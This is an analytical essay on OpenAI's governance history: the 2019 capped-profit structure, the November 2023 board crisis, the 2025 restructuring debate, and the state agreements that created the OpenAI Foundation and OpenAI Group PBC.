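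The 2004 ruling did not apply to OpenAI, because the ruling concerns companies that a charity co-owns and that are taxed as partnerships, and the charity owned OpenAI LP's general partner outright. OpenAI followed the ruling's guidance anyway. Its tax return described a partnership agreement that put charitable purposes ahead of other participants' profits, barred anything that would jeopardize the tax exemption, and required dealings with the nonprofit to be at market terms or better. OpenAI's operating company also chose to be taxed as a corporation, which kept its income from passing through to the charity as unrelated business income. A charity with too much of that income can lose its exemption.

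None of these authorities, as Aprill and colleagues describe them, depended on a profit cap. The video company in the 2004 ruling had no limit on what it could earn from its half of the venture. The cap may have helped OpenAI show that private gain was limited, but the nonprofit's control of the business protected its status as a charity. Fried and Reiter likewise think that OpenAI's nonprofit status probably required its self-appointed directors, or people they chose, to run the business. On that view, the control that later caused investors so much trouble resulted largely from OpenAI's having started as a nonprofit.

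### Who designed it

No law professor is known to have helped design the capped-profit company. The 2019 announcement credits none, and Sutskever told his Stanford audience only that "we came up with an idea" he believed was unique. *The Verge*'s coverage of the trial in Musk's lawsuit, reproduced in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, reports that Altman sent Musk a four-page term sheet for the for-profit in 2018, and that Musk admitted on the stand that he had not read all of it.

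Somebody with legal training clearly drafted the documents, and the resemblance between OpenAI's tax return and the 2004 IRS ruling suggests a lawyer who knew the tax law of charities well. Distinctive wording can show influence, but this wording traces to the IRS rather than to corporate law scholarship. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz published their analysis in January 2024, almost five years after the structure came into use, and explained a design that others had made.

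### November 2023

On the morning of November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were OpenAI employees. The three outsiders were Helen Toner of Georgetown University, Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. In 2019 outsiders had outnumbered employees five to three. Removing a director took a majority, so the outsiders now needed one employee to vote with them, and Sutskever joined them.

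Around noon the board told Altman by video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman resigned in protest. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision a few minutes before the announcement.

The directors' reasons are still in dispute. Newspapers reported that some of them thought Altman was expanding too fast at the expense of safety, and that he had clashed with Toner over a paper she co-wrote, which criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Toner denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI down and said the issue was the board's ability to supervise the company. Both accounts could be true, since a board needs honest answers from its chief executive to supervise safety.

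The board's dismissal of Altman was legally effective. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote. It publicly reaffirmed its partnership with the company and privately pressed the board to reinstate Altman, as did Thrive Capital, another investor.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the documents, though people have often quoted it as proof that the board was acting irrationally. The investors had signed papers warning that they might get nothing. In 2019 Brockman had said on a podcast that OpenAI's goal was for AGI to go well for the world, whoever built it. Frazier notes that courts in Delaware and California may consider such outside statements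 when they interpret a charity's purpose. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* adds that Kwon reportedly accused Toner personally of violating her duties, though under the nonprofit structure she owed them to humanity.

On November 19 the board stood by its decision to dismiss Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, with colleagues from OpenAI. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

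The employees had a great deal of money at stake, since a sale of existing shares at the time valued OpenAI at $80 billion to $90 billion. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter would have meant more from people with no interest in cashing in. That's fair, but many of the signatories may have sincerely believed that OpenAI would do more good with Altman than without him.

On November 22 the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive, and every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, and Sutskever and Murati eventually left to found rival companies.

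The board kept all its legal powers throughout those five days. The investors never needed a vote, because the employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them. According to Ithildin, Microsoft's agreements also gave it broad rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology, so it could have put the departing staff to work on much the same systems. The nonprofit would have kept full control of the company, but almost no employees would have remained. Scholars still disagree about whether a better board could have held out or should never have tried.

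### What the nonprofit scholars made of it

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the press should have focused on the charity and its purposes instead of on Altman, a manager whom the charity's directors had to supervise. If the reports were accurate, the directors who dismissed him were doing their job by asking whether he was running the company to advance those purposes. But the three scholars also concluded that Altman had accumulated so much power that he, not the board, was in charge. They wrote that even the most careful structure is "for naught" unless the directors carry out their duties.

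They doubted whether the new board could or would put the charity first, and set out what the law would require if it did not. To dissolve the nonprofit or change its purposes to suit the business, the directors would have to follow the procedures in the bylaws and state law, which typically include notice to the officials who supervise charities. Any sale of the charity's assets would have to be at fair market value, with the proceeds going to another charity. Federal tax law offers less protection for OpenAI's particular mission, because the IRS checks only that a charity has some valid purpose, and a charity can report a change of purpose on its annual return.

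The scholars worried more about a quieter outcome, in which the business works for profit without any change on paper. There would be no easily measured result to check, such as a regular payment from the business to the nonprofit. They thought a public showdown might at least produce an identifiable violation that an attorney general could act on.

### Why investors wanted it gone

Altman's plan to end the nonprofit's control became public in September 2024, along with news that he would take billions of dollars in equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI (2024) made the case for a new structure that December. It had raised about $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, and by 2024 the largest companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI said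 investors were willing to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

The cap on returns was poorly suited to raising ever larger sums. OpenAI lowered the cap for new investors as it made progress, because they took less risk, but it needed most of its money late. The investors putting in the most money therefore got the least generous terms, and the board was free never to pay them. They had also seen the board dismiss the chief executive with only a few minutes' notice to OpenAI's largest investor. OpenAI's post does not mention the dismissal, but investors are unlikely to have forgotten it.

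Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, then made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company with a corporation that had no profit cap. According to Obsolete, investors in OpenAI's 2024 funding round and the SoftBank round that followed could reclaim $26.6 billion if the conversion failed. This claim rests on press reports because the terms are private. If the figure is right, it was almost twice what Microsoft had invested over five years. The 2019 agreement did not oblige the board to deliver any profit to investors, whereas the new terms could require it to return their money.

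OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to turn the for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board, through the general partner | The public benefit corporation |
| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | Balance stockholders, people affected and the mission |
| Investors' return | Capped | Uncapped |
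| Nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a value set by independent advisers |
| Nonprofit's work | Controlling the business | Charitable projects in health care, education and science |

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change besides money. The first was that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, although in 2019 OpenAI had presented that restriction as the point of the design. The second, stronger reason was that the structure left the nonprofit unable to do much except control the business. A charity whose only asset is control cannot pay for a clinic, whereas OpenAI expected shares in the new company to make its nonprofit one of the best resourced in history.

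Whether the nonprofit would gain from the exchange depends on how much OpenAI pays out. In the earlier example of a single investor with a $100 billion limit, suppose the nonprofit swaps its claim for a quarter of the shares. If the company pays out $100 billion in total, the nonprofit gets $25 billion instead of nothing. The two arrangements are equal at about $133 billion, and above that the nonprofit does worse with the shares. At $1 trillion, it gets $250 billion instead of $900 billion. The nonprofit would therefore be much worse off with the shares if OpenAI became as rich as its founders said it would.

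The advisers would have had to value that remote possibility, as well as control of a leading AI developer, which has no obvious market price. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that giving up control would itself breach the directors' duty to the charity's beneficiaries. In May, OpenAI (2025) dropped its plan to give up nonprofit control but kept its plan to remove the profit cap.

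## Law professors' letters to the state attorneys general

On April 17, 2025, more than 30 people wrote to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control of the business. Not for Private Gain (2025), the group behind the letter, published it on April 23, and twelve days later OpenAI gave up that part of its plan. The letter may not have been decisive, because by then OpenAI was also facing investigations by both officials, a petition from California charities, a lawsuit from Elon Musk and deadlines set by its investors.

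### Who wrote it and who signed it

Law professors signed the letter, but campaigners and a former OpenAI lawyer did most of the writing. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* names the main authors as Page Hedley, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI; and Tyler Whitmer, who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that noticed xAI's change of status. The journalist who writes Obsolete disclosed that he had once consulted for Hedley's former employer and that his sponsor funds Encode AI. These ties are relevant to his judgments of OpenAI, though they matter little for a list of names.

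Eight legal academics signed. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Michael Dorff of UCLA work on corporate law, and Katharina Pistor of Columbia works on corporate law and finance. Samuel Brunson of Loyola University Chicago is a tax scholar. Anu Bradford of Columbia studies European and technology regulation, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard studies constitutional and internet law, and Marc Rotenberg of Georgetown studies privacy. Kevin Werbach teaches legal studies at Wharton. The economists Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Luigi Zingales also signed, as did the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and ten people who had worked at OpenAI, including Hedley.

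The signatories had less expertise in charity law, which the letter's argument relied on. Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, whose article was the fullest legal account of OpenAI's structure, did not sign.

### Why control had no price

The signatories started from the purpose clause in the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, as OpenAI amended them in April 2020. The clause commits the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and rules out "the private gain of any person". They read the clause as allowing OpenAI to serve this purpose either by building AGI itself or by helping someone else build it, so they argued that OpenAI had to show the new structure would leave humanity better off, not just that it would help OpenAI build AGI first.

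Delaware courts consider outside statements about such a clause only if its wording is ambiguous, while California courts admit them more readily. The letter covers both possibilities by quoting OpenAI extensively. Asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation (PBC), Greg Brockman answered that it needed custom-written rules, including full control by the nonprofit. In 2025, the company was proposing to adopt the PBC form.

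The argument then relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court case. The court held that people who run a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have a special duty to advance it, and that an action posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose is ultra vires, meaning beyond the corporation's powers. Approval by directors without a conflict of interest does not make such an act valid. If giving up control was such a threat, the attorneys general would not have needed to prove that any director was conflicted or careless.

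OpenAI could reply that falling behind its rivals was the greater threat, since a nonprofit that controls a failed laboratory cannot protect anyone. The signatories answered that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI wins. They cited press reports that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing and had not given its safety team the computing power it promised. They argued that OpenAI differed from its competitors because of the nonprofit's duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. They added that if the aim was for an American company to beat a Chinese one, OpenAI could help another American company.

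The letter's most distinctive claim was that no sale price could make up for the charity's loss of control. Money for health care and education, however useful, would not replace a say in how AGI is developed. The authors compared the sale to a hypothetical charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

The professors also cited the Hershey case that Klick and Sitkoff criticized, in which a Pennsylvania court doubted that any premium could make up for the charity's loss of control over the chocolate company. The argument is stronger for OpenAI, because its charity exists to influence one technology and controlled one of the few companies building it, while Hershey's charity runs a school that it could fund from other investments.

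Even so, the "no price" claim goes too far. Obsolete suggested that the nonprofit might serve its mission better as an independent body with $150 billion, lobbying for binding limits on all AI developers, since a single company that slows down can be overtaken. The signatories conceded that money could in principle buy influence over AGI, but thought it could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already had. That is a factual judgment that depends on how much influence the nonprofit really had, and after November 2023 one could reasonably doubt that it had much. The signatories answered that OpenAI's failure to honor a commitment was a reason to enforce it, not a reason to remove it.

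### Six safeguards and what the signatories wanted done

Not for Private Gain compared OpenAI's existing structure with its December 2024 plan, and in May did the same for the revised plan. The table below combines both comparisons.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the mission | Yes | No | Not by default |
| Leaders owe the mission a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | Not by default |
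| Investors' profits are capped | Yes | Reportedly not | No |
| Most directors must be independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default | Not by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing and help a safety-minded rival close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The first column is somewhat generous. The promise to help a rival comes from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles rather than its certificate of incorporation, and nobody is known to have tried to enforce it. At trial in 2026, a lawyer for Musk pointed out that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft had extended Microsoft's access to cover AGI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

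The signatories asked Bonta and Jennings to put thirteen sets of questions to OpenAI. The questions included what had changed between May 2023, when Altman told Congress that these safeguards kept the company to its mission, and September 2024. They also included whether the board had formally approved investments that depended on the restructuring, and who would have any recourse if the new company harmed humanity.

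The signatories also asked the two attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep all six safeguards. Because those safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them, the signatories wanted changes to the board too. They asked for the removal of any director who had compromised the decision, a majority with no financial interest in the business, a separate staff and budget for the board, and possibly an independent overseer. Together, these measures would have left OpenAI's nonprofit stronger than it had been in 2023.

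### The California charities' petition

A different coalition of more than fifty California charities, foundations and labor groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, had already petitioned Bonta on April 9. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) describes the filing as a formal petition, which, unlike an open letter, would oblige his office to respond.

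The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accuses OpenAI of letting private investors benefit from charitable assets. It accepts that the 2019 structure was technically lawful because it left the nonprofit in control, but argues that the events of November 2023 showed that this control did not work. It also objects to the 2020 amendment of the articles, the version on which the professors had based their case. The amendment dropped a commitment to open source technology soon after Microsoft's first investment, and the petition argues that OpenAI cannot use earlier donations for a changed purpose.

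The petition asked Bonta to treat OpenAI as California had treated nonprofit health insurers and hospitals that became businesses in the 1990s, when the state made them hand over their full value to new independent foundations. It asked him to value the charity's assets at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount that Musk and fellow investors had offered for them in February, and to halt the restructuring until then. Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, told Politico that the coalition was not trying to stop the conversion for good, according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*. The petitioners were therefore demanding a proper price for control that the professors thought OpenAI could not sell at any price.

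The petition also brought legal scholarship to Bonta's office, more visibly than the professors' signatures did. The petitioners relied on an article and a Columbia Law School blog post by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz to explain why the 2019 structure had been permissible and why the board's defeat in 2023 mattered.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary of Jenner & Block and William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, answered the petition on May 15. By then OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. It would also have to consent to any sale of the company or change to its mission.

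The lawyers made three legal arguments. The first was that OpenAI had not breached any charitable trust. Even if all the nonprofit's assets were held in trust, they wrote, those assets now consisted mainly of its stakes in the capped-profit company, which nobody had diverted. The nonprofit had received a capped stake in 2019 as fair payment for what it transferred, based on an independent valuation, and it also owned everything above the caps. The petition's precedents concerned very different conduct, such as telemarketers fraudulently collecting donations and charities allegedly giving their property to their own members.

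This is a good answer if the 2019 price was fair. Two law professors later gave opposing evidence on that question in Musk's lawsuit. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that the nonprofit's contribution of intellectual property had been valued at $60.8 million. At 100 times that sum, the nonprofit stood to receive $6.08 billion of the first $275 billion that OpenAI paid out. Microsoft stood to receive $92 billion, about fifteen times as much, and Schizer asked whether its contribution had been worth that much more. John Coates of Harvard Law School called Schizer's testimony repeatedly wrong and in places unsupported by any quantitative analysis, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

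Schizer's comparison leaves out the nonprofit's claim to everything beyond the $275 billion, though he noted that the limits on investors' returns rose by 20 percent a year, which reduced that claim. The court did not have to resolve the disagreement because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

On tax, OpenAI's lawyers argued that a charity may enrich employees and investors along the way if it keeps control of its mission, and gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company behind the Firefox browser. They also pointed out that Bonta's office, when it turned down a request from Musk in April, had said that tax status was a matter for the Internal Revenue Service.

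Last, they called the relief excessive, saying the petitioners wanted to halt a restructuring that OpenAI no longer intended and wanted a valuation that assumed a loss of control. The lawyers added that the health care cases of the 1990s rested on a California statute that covers only health facilities. This objection was probably the most damaging, since it took away the petition's best model. As Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* pointed out, the complaint that the petitioners had misdescribed the plan was unfair, because they had described it accurately on April 9 and OpenAI changed it afterwards.

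OpenAI's lawyers also suggested that its critics were repeating competitors' arguments, especially Musk's. Not for Private Gain responded that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one.

### How much control the nonprofit would keep

In May, Not for Private Gain (2025) sent the attorneys general a shorter letter about the revised plan. Dorff was the only law professor among its five signatories. They called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" but argued that control of a PBC is worth less than control of the old company.

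The nonprofit would lose power partly because a PBC's directors must balance profit against other interests, no matter who elects them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for favoring profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. The nonprofit had also run the old company, whereas a controlling stockholder elects directors but does not run the business. The attorneys general supervise only the nonprofit's board, so they would lose power too.

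The argument about replacement directors is less convincing than the rest. The authors called a PBC's obligation to its stated benefit "toothless", citing Dorff's 2023 book as evidence that stockholders had not enforced it in any reported case. But the obligation to consider stockholders' financial interests is hardly stricter, because § 365(b) protects almost any informed and disinterested choice. Directors chosen for their commitment to the mission could put it first most of the time without legal risk. The nonprofit would lose the guarantee that its directors *must* put the mission first, and would depend on choosing people who wanted to.

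The group proposed restoring the guarantee with a provision in the PBC's charter that directors owe their primary duty to the mission. It also asked that the nonprofit be able to dismiss directors and executives, or that the charter provide other enforcement as strong as the attorneys general's. Delaware allows any charter provision that does not conflict with state law. No court is known to have decided whether a rule that always puts the mission first conflicts with the statute requiring directors to balance the mission against other interests.

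### What moved OpenAI

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 6, 2024 | California's office questions OpenAI about moving charitable assets |
| December 27, 2024 | OpenAI proposes to end the nonprofit's control |
| February 2025 | Musk's group offers $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets |
| April 9, 2025 | California charities file their petition |
| April 17, 2025 | Not for Private Gain writes to both attorneys general |
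| May 5, 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control |

The best evidence points to the two attorneys general's offices, which could have blocked the plan in court. California's office had begun asking questions more than four months before the professors wrote. The Markup (2025) reported that a deputy attorney general, in the office's letter of December 6, quoted the clause in OpenAI's articles that dedicates its assets "irrevocably" to its charitable purpose. The professors therefore cannot have given California the idea that the articles restricted what OpenAI could do.

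Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote the statement in which OpenAI credited civic leaders and talks with both offices, and the reply of May 15 gives much the same account. Taylor did not say what the officials had demanded. He said only that the board decided "after" hearing from them, a careful choice of word that leaves open whether they caused the decision. Crediting them suggests they had some influence, since a company has little reason to credit its regulators with a decision they had nothing to do with, though OpenAI also had good reason to keep them friendly while they were still reviewing the rest of the plan.

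"Civic leaders" fits the petitioners better than the professors. In the reply, OpenAI's lawyers called the petitioners "civic and nonprofit leaders," and the company had recently appointed a commission of such people, including the union organizer Dolores Huerta, to advise its nonprofit. If Taylor meant the petitioners, OpenAI's offer was odd, because they had asked for the charity's assets to go to independent organizations and OpenAI offered to keep the existing board in control.

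Musk's influence is harder to determine. Bonta's office refused to let him sue in the state's name, and Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office did not see how his suit served the public interest. His offer to buy the nonprofit's assets may have mattered more than the suit. In February the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, a possible defense against a hostile bid, so some form of continued control was under discussion two months before either coalition wrote. Musk's offer had also publicly put a price on the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's lawyers later argued that the offer was irrelevant because there was no change of control. Keeping the nonprofit in control spared OpenAI an argument about what it was worth, though nobody has shown that this was the board's reason.

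Pressure from investors explains why part of the plan survived. SoftBank alone could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion if OpenAI did not simplify its structure, and OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many others had declined to invest at all. Bloomberg had reported that the 2024 funding round was oversubscribed, which is consistent with the lawyers' claim if those who did invest expected the structure to change. Zingales argued in a statement with the April letter that capping returns at 100 times the investment did not really hinder fundraising, though later investors had lower caps.

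The revised plan dropped the cap and gave investors ordinary stock. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reports that Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". Taylor, speaking about who controlled OpenAI, called the plan "extremely close" to the existing structure. SoftBank's finance chief, speaking about his company's money, told analysts that "nothing has really changed" from the previous plan.

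Little of the outcome can be attributed to the professors alone. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, which was what the professors most wanted, but the nonprofit already had control, and the attorneys general had their own reasons to insist on it. The May plan did not include the requests that were distinctively the professors', such as keeping the profit cap and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI. The professors may have helped by showing the two elected attorneys general that prominent scholars would support them against a company worth $300 billion, but no director or official is known to have said so.

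Not for Private Gain made one smaller request that matches OpenAI's promises more closely. In May it asked that the nonprofit be able to dismiss the PBC's directors, a power that press reports had described as undecided, and OpenAI promised this in its reply of May 15. The two documents appeared so close together that the request may not have come first, and the attorneys general's offices may well have asked for the same thing. Whitmer welcomed the promise but called it "a far cry" from the direct control the nonprofit had before. In October, Bonta and Jennings agreed with OpenAI on what else the nonprofit would keep.

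## The October 2025 agreements between OpenAI and the two states

Bonta and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI rather than suing to stop the restructuring, and agreed not to object in return for written commitments. The commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and OpenAI's nonprofit signed on October 27, and in a Statement of No Objection, which Jennings issued the next day. OpenAI then completed the restructuring, in which its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group PBC.

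The two documents contain nearly the same terms. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), released the following month by the Not For Private Gain coalition, counted 20 concessions, most of which both states obtained. Only California obtained a commitment to keep the headquarters of both organizations in the state. That commitment has little to do with AGI benefiting humanity, but it would clearly appeal to an official elected in California.

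Bonta agreed not to object provided that OpenAI had given his office accurate information and left out nothing material, and that the financial terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. He reserved all his other rights, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. In Delaware, Jennings had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the deal.

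### Who chooses the directors

The Foundation holds a special class of shares in OpenAI Group, known as Class N. The Foundation's board can appoint and remove the company's directors, but the memorandum describes only its power to appoint them as "sole." The company's charter, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

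The other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director without the Foundation's support. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company when the deal closed, Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, about 90 percent of the other votes would have to go against the director, which is impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Even so, the rule gives directors some reason not to annoy investors.

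OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or its material assets, change the mission in its charter, amend its governance guidelines, or create new shares that vote on directors, apart from some shares issued in acquisitions. These approval rights last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and its board is free to give them up.

The states would get advance notice of major changes but no vote on them. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move out of the state. That is one day more than California requires of any charity disposing of substantially all its assets. But the notice does not count until it includes every material fact, and Bonta's office can hire experts to review the deal at the Foundation's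 expense. To stop a change he opposes, Bonta would still have to persuade OpenAI or a judge.

### Mission before money, on one subject

In April the law professors and their co-signatories had asked that every other goal, including profit, rank below the mission. OpenAI agreed to this only for safety and security issues. On those issues, the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On all other issues, directors have the usual duty to balance the mission with the interests of stockholders and others.

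Suppose OpenAI has a new model ready in June, and its testers want six more weeks because they are unsure whether it would help hackers. The delay would cost $500 million in sales. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost sales against the risk and release the model. OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to count the $500 million as a loss to stockholders. They could probably still argue that the money would pay for research that serves the mission, or that a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead. OpenAI made much the same arguments for its restructuring.

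The rule fits awkwardly with the balancing duty in § 365, and the memorandum's drafters relied instead on § 141(a), which lets a charter limit the board's power to run the company. A stockholder could ask a court to strike the rule down, but she would gain little, because § 365(b) already protects directors who make an informed decision to put safety first. The rule matters more for directors who put money first, because § 365(b) would otherwise protect them too.

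OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not clearly cover lobbying, where the company's revenue and the public's safety can conflict. It is also unclear whether the rule covers how much computing power safety researchers get, which the coalition had complained about in April.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It existed before the restructuring, and the memorandum required it to stay in the nonprofit. The company and the Foundation must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

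The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk. It can also halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Those thresholds are in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. The memorandum does not bar the other members from the company's board. When the deal closed, every other Foundation director sat on both boards, so Kolter was the only committee member who was a director of the Foundation alone.

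The public cannot see how far the committee's powers extend. The nonprofit's board defined them in a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published, and the contract is not public either. Under the memorandum, the approval right must be consistent with "current practice" before the restructuring, which outsiders cannot check. The memorandum also spells out a power to halt releases but not training or testing, so the committee's authority over those depends on how broadly one reads "mitigation measures" and on the unpublished documents. Bonta has more access than the public, because OpenAI must send him the contract and notify him before any material change to the committee's authority.

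### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also directors of OpenAI Group. If the Foundation considered removing one of the company's directors, nearly everyone voting would be that director's colleague on the company's board.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, since a Foundation board without seats at the company would know less about it and might be as isolated as the board was in November 2023. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep two sets of duties apart. If most of them came to favor the company, the coalition wrote, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless".

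The attorneys general obtained three partial remedies. Within a year, the Foundation had to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties, including when to put the charity first, but the company's own chief compliance officer gives it, together with outside lawyers.

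### Ordinary shares instead of capped returns

The restructuring ended the profit caps, and all of OpenAI Group's owners now hold ordinary stock that grows in value with the company. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, explains in The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* that without the restructuring, the $6.6 billion investors put in during late 2024 would have become debt.

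The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which valued the whole company at about $500 billion. As a rough comparison, the old structure gave the nonprofit $6.08 billion of the first $275 billion, by Schizer's figure at trial, and a claim to everything beyond that.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit under the old caps | Foundation with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
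| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

The table understates the advantage of the new structure by putting the break-even point at $363 billion. The true figure was higher, because the caps were due to rise by 20 percent a year and later investors would have had caps of their own. However, the table also leaves out a disadvantage of the new structure, which is that the Foundation's share shrinks as OpenAI issues stock. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 could have reduced the share to 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion.

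The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares are involved. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would tempt the Foundation to favor speed over caution. The concern is reasonable, but the risk is probably modest. As OpenAI describes it, the warrant depends on the share price when the 15 years end, so rushing out a model in 2026 would help the Foundation only if the resulting rise in price lasted until 2040.

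The nonprofit also lost its special claim to AGI, which OpenAI's license to Microsoft had once excluded. Fortune (2025) reported that the new deal gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models that an independent panel has verified as AGI. The Foundation can influence what happens to AGI only through the committee and through its own power over the company's directors.

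### What the letters asked for and what OpenAI agreed to

The table compares the final terms with the main demands in Not For Private Gain's April 2025 open letter, its shorter May letter (Not For Private Gain, 2025), and the California charities' petition.

| Demand | Made in | Final terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit keeps control of the business | April letter | Foundation chooses the directors and can veto some changes, but no longer runs the business | Partly met |
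| Mission ranks above every other goal | Both letters | On safety and security only | Partly met |
| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the mission | Both letters | They supervise the Foundation's board and can enforce the agreements | Partly met |
| Investors' profits stay capped | April letter | Ordinary stock without caps | Not met |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | April letter | No such right | Not met |
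| OpenAI will stop competing and help a safety-minded rival close to AGI | April letter | Company adopts the principles that include this promise, but not in its certificate of incorporation | Partly met |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the business | April letter | Most must be independent, as the company's board judges it | Partly met |
| Nonprofit's board has the staff and budget it needs | April letter | Company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Partly met |
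| Directors who compromised the decision leave | April letter | No such term | Not met |
| Nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors | May letter | Yes | Met |
| Nonprofit can dismiss the company's executives | May letter | Only by way of the directors | Not met |
| Nonprofit's powers are safe from dilution | May letter | Foundation must approve new shares that elect directors, apart from some issued in acquisitions | Met |
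| State values the charity's assets at $97.4 billion or more | Petition | Stake worth about $130 billion | Met |
| The money goes to independent foundations | Petition | The existing directors stay in charge | Not met |

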